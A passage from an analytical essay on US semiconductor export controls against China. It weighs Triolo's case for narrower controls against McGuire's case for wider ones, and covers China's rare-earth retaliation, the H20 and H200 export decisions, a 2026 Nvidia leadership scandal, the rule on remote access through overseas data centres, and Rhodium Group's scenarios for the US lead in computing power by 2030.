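McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, agrees with Triolo that American toolmakers have lost business to allied ones. He told Congress in November 2025 that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron had more than tripled their revenue from Chinese organisations that American firms could not freely supply. But he concludes that Washington should widen the controls and make its allies match them.

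He starts from China's dependence on foreign tools. They account for 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost of an advanced fab, and the five big toolmakers hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market. He thinks a fab with only Chinese tools could probably make nothing better than 90 nm chips, which first went on sale in 2004. He also argues that the controls have worked. China was two generations behind the leading manufacturers in advanced logic chips in 2019 and three behind by 2025.

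McGuire blames the gaps between American and allied rules for much of what China can still do. The Netherlands and Japan match the American list of tools banned for all of China. But they let their companies sell less advanced tools to China's advanced fabs and components to Chinese toolmakers. They also largely let those companies service machines at the advanced fabs. He doubts that China could keep its DUV machines running without ASML's engineers.

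He therefore wants to ban sales to China of every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the size all advanced fabs use. The United States would apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule to 33 countries that are now exempt, including Japan and the Netherlands, until they adopted equivalent controls. It would also restrict servicing by foreign engineers and bar fabs anywhere in the world from using American and Chinese tools together.

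These measures would stop Tokyo Electron from taking American firms' orders, but they would also end much of the American firms' business in China, since many fabs making older chips use 300 mm wafers too. McGuire does not estimate the loss. The Select Committee offers a partial answer by quoting two chief executives. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, said that if China could not build fabs, "the fabs would be built somewhere else", and KLA's Rick Wallace said much the same. That is plausible if China can't build them. If Chinese toolmakers can equip the fabs instead, the fabs will be built in China and the foreign firms will lose the sales. How much those firms would lose therefore depends largely on whether McGuire is right about 90 nm or Triolo is right that Chinese tools are catching up quickly.

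Triolo also doubts that allies would go along. Their toolmakers are national champions and major employers, and he says the Japanese, Dutch and South Korean governments have resented American pressure for more than three years. South Korea has another reason for caution, because Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China. In January 2026 Washington renewed the two companies' temporary permission to bring in American tools. Triolo points out that for them to expand there, Washington will have to approve tools well beyond the limits it sets for Chinese memory makers.

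Washington could try to compel its allies to join the controls. ChinaTalk said the Biden administration was reluctant to do so because it preferred cooperation after the first Trump term. But the more products the controls cover, the more an allied government has to give up by joining. This is the best link between Triolo's complaint about breadth and the toolmakers' losses. Without that link, the evidence that foreign rivals gained is an argument against acting alone, and McGuire could use it as easily as Triolo does.

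### China's controls on minerals

China dominates the supply of several metals used in chips, batteries and weapons. It also refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that go into the strong magnets in electric motors and missile guidance systems. Triolo argues that American chip controls led Beijing to use this position. The order of events supports his claim for some of China's measures but not all.

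| China's measure | American or allied action around the same time |
|---|---|
| July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch controls on DUV machines, announced three days earlier |
| October 2023: licences for graphite | BIS chip package, three days earlier |
| December 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | BIS chip package, one day earlier |
| February 2025: licences for tungsten and four other metals | New US tariffs, which took effect the same day |
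| April 2025: licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs, announced two days earlier |
| October 2025: licences for five more rare earths, and rules for foreign-made goods | BIS Affiliates Rule, ten days earlier |

Triolo stresses Beijing's April 2025 licensing most, and it looks like a response to tariffs. Beijing announced it on the same day as its retaliatory tariff of 34 per cent. Washington blocked Nvidia's H20 several days later, so that block can't have been the cause.

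Triolo answers that the licensing system had been "in the making since 2022", and that the cumulative effect of US controls made Beijing take it seriously. On this account, China acted when it did because of the tariffs, but it had developed the system in response to the chip controls. This is probably partly right, since China had first tried controls on gallium and graphite. But Beijing knew that minerals gave it leverage before the October 2022 rules. It had cut rare earth shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, and its general export control law dates from 2020.

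The case that export controls provoked retaliation is much stronger for October 2025. The Affiliates Rule had extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. China copied the American approach in response, claiming authority over some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths and requiring closer review of uses in advanced chipmaking. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, each side suspended its new rules for a year as part of a truce that also lowered tariffs.

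China's suspension was due to run until 10 November 2026. It did not cover the April 2025 licences, so Beijing could keep refusing individual buyers during the truce. Triolo thinks Beijing is unlikely ever to approve sales for American military use, and quotes a senior Chinese trade official as saying that rare earths must not come back "in missile guidance systems". He expects the United States to need many years and hundreds of billions of dollars to replace Chinese suppliers.

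He also predicts that the threat will restrain American policy towards China for a decade. There is already some evidence of restraint. In July 2025 US officials linked the return of H20 sales to a deal over magnets, and in February 2026, Triolo reports, the Pentagon withdrew an updated list of Chinese military companies under pressure from the White House. Yet two months later the Commerce Department stopped some tool shipments to Hua Hong, so the threat has not prevented all new controls.

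McGuire's testimony proposes much wider controls but does not discuss retaliation, which is a serious omission. Triolo blames chip controls for retaliation that tariffs did at least as much to cause. From 2022 to 2024, China responded to chip controls alone by restricting a few minor metals and graphite. It introduced the far more damaging rare earth licensing requirements only after Washington had also started a tariff war.

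## Whether the controls slow Chinese AI, and what Triolo would do instead

Triolo doubts that the controls hold back Chinese AI in ways that make the United States safer. If they did, the lost sales and rare earth shortages might be worth bearing, but he thinks the government, which did no cost-benefit analysis in 2022, has yet to show that they do.

### The military argument and the superintelligence argument

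When Triolo wrote his essay in early 2026, he saw no evidence that any military had gained a decisive new capability from generative AI. China's leading developers are private companies with mostly civilian customers. He found no sign that DeepSeek, the Chinese lab best known abroad, worked directly for the government, and noted that it had only 139 engineers and researchers when it released its R1 model in January 2025. He added that American labs openly work with the US military.

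"Decisive" is a demanding test, though. A model could help an army plan operations or break into networks without deciding a war, and the controls are meant to work before a decisive capability exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists cyber-espionage, disinformation and help with weapons of mass destruction among the dangers. Triolo can fairly reply that listing dangers doesn't show how much the controls reduce them.

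Triolo separately addresses the argument that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the winner will gain an advantage large enough to force the loser to submit. He calls this advantage theoretical and places it five to ten years away, which makes it a weak reason to accept serious harm now.

Others expect it much sooner. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, describes a dispute about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Models can't yet build their successors without human help, but Goujon and Reynolds think they may be able to soon. Anthropic and many China hawks believe the United States has a short period in which its greater computing power could decide the race. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects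 ordinary, gradual progress. If the hawks are right, delaying China by even a year or two could matter enormously, whatever happens to its chip industry afterwards. If progress is gradual, the long-term drawbacks Triolo describes matter more.

Triolo also thinks Washington misjudges what Beijing wants from AI. China's AI+ plan aims to spread AI through 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, and he argues that companies can do this with "good enough" models running on larger numbers of weaker GPUs. He says Beijing therefore sees the controls as an attempt to slow China's economic growth. But using AI on that scale takes a lot of computing power, so a shortage of GPUs would still hurt the plan.

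### DeepSeek as evidence

Triolo's main evidence that the controls have failed is the steady release of strong Chinese models. DeepSeek's are the most famous and convinced many people that he was right, but they are ambiguous evidence because DeepSeek built them with American chips that the controls did not yet cover. According to its technical report, the company trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs. The H800 was a slowed-down H100 that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

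DeepSeek has also said that it is short of chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models and attributed the gap to training it with less computation.

Defenders of the controls can accept this. They need to show only that each good model costs China more and that Chinese labs can train and run fewer of them. Triolo points to the methods Chinese labs use to get more out of their chips, such as mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model runs at a time, and low-precision arithmetic. But American labs can use the same methods on more chips.

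The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. That is a short lag for labs with so much less computing power. Rhodium Group expects the United States to have about six times as much as Chinese firms in 2027 unless enforcement tightens. The lag may be short because computing power matters less than the hawks believe, or because following a method takes fewer resources than discovering it. A shortage may also do most of its harm after training, by limiting how many customers a lab can serve. Settling the matter would require knowing what Chinese labs would have built with free access to Nvidia's best chips, which nobody can observe.

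Leaks in the controls make the comparison even harder. Besides stockpiling chips before each ban, Chinese companies have rented them in data centres abroad and bought smuggled ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million GPUs. By comparison, Huawei was reported to be making 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026.

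A strong model trained on such chips is good evidence of how well the controls are enforced, but it is very little evidence of what an enforced ban would do. Triolo agrees that restricted chips get through the controls. He thinks this happens because the controls are too broad, and he wants officials to enforce a much shorter list.

### What Triolo would control

Triolo sets out three options for Washington: ban all sales of advanced AI hardware and chipmaking tools to China, keep the present thresholds, or adopt a sliding scale that moves with the industry. He favours the third. His proposals are fairly specific:

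- Only the newest GPUs would count as cutting-edge. He suggests drawing the line at Nvidia's Rubin or Feynman generation.
- The threshold for advanced logic chips would move from 16/14 nm to 3 or 2 nm, and the controls on tools would move with it.
- Washington would lift all controls on memory chips and the tools for making them, and reconsider YMTC's place on the Entity List.
- BIS would review the thresholds regularly, including their economic effects, and consult a standing panel of industry experts.
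- Agencies would coordinate more closely and stop spending resources on the smuggling of older GPUs, among which he includes the H200.

Triolo's GPU proposal is looser than it sounds. The H20 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Blackwell came next, and Triolo called it the most advanced available when he wrote, with Rubin due later in 2026 and Feynman in 2028. Starting the restrictions at Rubin would have let Nvidia sell China the best GPUs then on the market, and starting them at Feynman would leave every Nvidia GPU unrestricted until 2028. The sliding scale that Sullivan dropped allowed for a US lead of about two generations, while Triolo's would limit that lead to one generation at most and, for a while, eliminate it.

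If the node threshold moved to 3 nm, no Chinese fab would face end-use controls for now, because none is close to 3 nm. But chipmakers use the same EUV machines at 5 nm as at 3 nm, so officials would have to decide whether an EUV machine counts as a 3 nm tool. If they decided it didn't, China could buy the equipment it has found hardest to copy.

Triolo's case against the memory controls is stronger for NAND than for DRAM. The most plausible reason he can find for listing YMTC, a NAND maker, is that it might supply Huawei with storage chips for smartphones, which no one has identified as a security threat. YMTC is suing to obtain BIS documents about the decision. Triolo also argues that the controls have held back memory production in China, including at Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants, while AI data centres have pushed demand to record levels. But lifting every memory control would presumably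 also remove the limits on HBM, a type of DRAM that Huawei needs for its AI processors.

Regular reviews would deal with outdated thresholds, but the advisory panel would need some protection against self-interest, because the companies that know most about where the frontier lies also have the most to gain from changing the thresholds.

### The H20 and the H200

Washington has already tried part of this approach. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, with a presumption of denial. Triolo says officials had realised that the chip, though too weak to train the best models, was very good at inference, the work of running a finished model. The administration had reversed its decision by July.

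David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, and Huang argued for keeping Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. They reasoned that if those developers kept writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei would have fewer customers and less money for research. Beijing took offence at this language, and Triolo thinks it probably told companies not to buy the chips. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in April 2025, nearly all from before the ban. For the quarter that ended in October, with sales permitted again, it reported about $50 million.

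In December 2025 Trump approved the H200, a much stronger chip, for export to China. BIS published the terms in January. According to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, BIS would judge applications case by case, charge a 25 per cent tariff, require third-party testing and strict checks on customers, and cap sales there at half the volume sold in the United States. Triolo doubted that Beijing would let companies comply, since they would have to reveal their own customers.

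Critics thought these terms far too generous. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that the cap would allow exports of about 890,000 GPUs. It predicted that they would seriously boost Chinese AI, including AI for the military, because no one could feasibly control what buyers did with the chips. Triolo replies that the H200 was more than 18 months behind the frontier and that the permitted buyers were private companies doing overwhelmingly civilian work.

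Triolo says BIS had approved no exports by late February 2026. It seems to have granted some licences since, because Rhodium's December analysis considers what would happen if Washington withdrew them. It is unclear how many H200s Nvidia has delivered under those licences, so the hopes and fears about these sales have not been properly tested.

Experience with the H20 weakened the argument that selling American chips to China keeps it dependent on them, because Beijing could discourage purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the H200. Sales would help Chinese labs train frontier models in the short term, but they did not appear to be altering China's drive to replace American chips.

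Another reason to doubt that H200 sales would slow Chinese chipmaking is that Huawei can't make enough AI chips to meet Chinese demand. An imported H200 therefore adds to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei. Imports could still keep developers used to Nvidia's software, which might matter once Huawei can make enough chips, but that benefit is slow and uncertain, while the gain for Chinese labs is large and immediate. Triolo's other argument for the sales is stronger, that they bring American firms revenue from a chip that is no longer the best.

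### The Nvidia scandal and the rule on overseas data centres

In early November 2026, leaks revealed that Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. US officials were investigating the Singapore data-centre company over the supply of American computing power to Chinese customers, and reports described her as a suspected Chinese agent. Huang resigned on 12 November, as the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) reported. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later after Trump intervened, according to Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

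The espionage allegations remain unproven. In remarks prepared for Congress, Huang said he had not believed she was a spy or that he had given her confidential information, according to a Fortune commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reported that Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang but urged Nvidia to keep investigating its export compliance internally. Megaspeed said it took its obligations under US export law "extremely seriously".

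The suspicions about Megaspeed's business matter more for export policy. The company is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China in violation of the controls (Tang, 2026, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*). It is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to chips outside China, which a loophole in the rules allowed at the time (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). Rhodium Group also cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that the department put off listing Megaspeed for months. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List on 23 November.

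By then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had closed the rental loophole with a rule. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

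Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Those already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

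BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign fabs. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI, and suggests Chinese labs may respond by training at home and running their models overseas.

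Hawks concluded that Washington had never seriously tried to enforce its controls. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accused it of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes". Emily Harding of CSIS said some policymakers felt misled by the claim that selling China chips would hold back its industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026). Sacks instead suggested that Huang's support for open-source AI had partly motivated the attacks on him, and presented his fall as a victory for Anthropic's allies.

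Triolo's essay predates these events, but the scandal supports his complaint that BIS cannot police controls this wide. It also makes his remedy harder to accept, because his sliding scale would legalize much of the trade that investigators are now trying to trace. The new rule instead expands the controls and gives BIS far more to monitor.

### Two scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group modelled two directions for US policy. In the first, Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese firms rent American computing power through the big US cloud companies. In the second, Washington strictly enforces the controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The figures compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms.

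| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in every column. The advantage is huge if Chinese chipmaking stays weak and modest if it grows quickly. But these comparisons assume the same Chinese output under both policies, and Triolo's central claim is that the controls increase it. If he were completely right, so that strict enforcement led to fast growth and deals led to slow growth, strict enforcement would produce a larger US lead in 2027, but by 2030 the gap would be five times under either policy.

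That is the most favourable case for him. The controls don't seem to have sped up Chinese lithography, which advanced chips depend on, so some of the larger lead in computing power would probably last until 2030. Its value would still depend on whether it produces better models or military strength, which Rhodium's ratios don't measure.

Goujon and Reynolds expect Washington to end up between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and White House rivalries will keep it from committing to either. Beijing would keep replacing American suppliers regardless.
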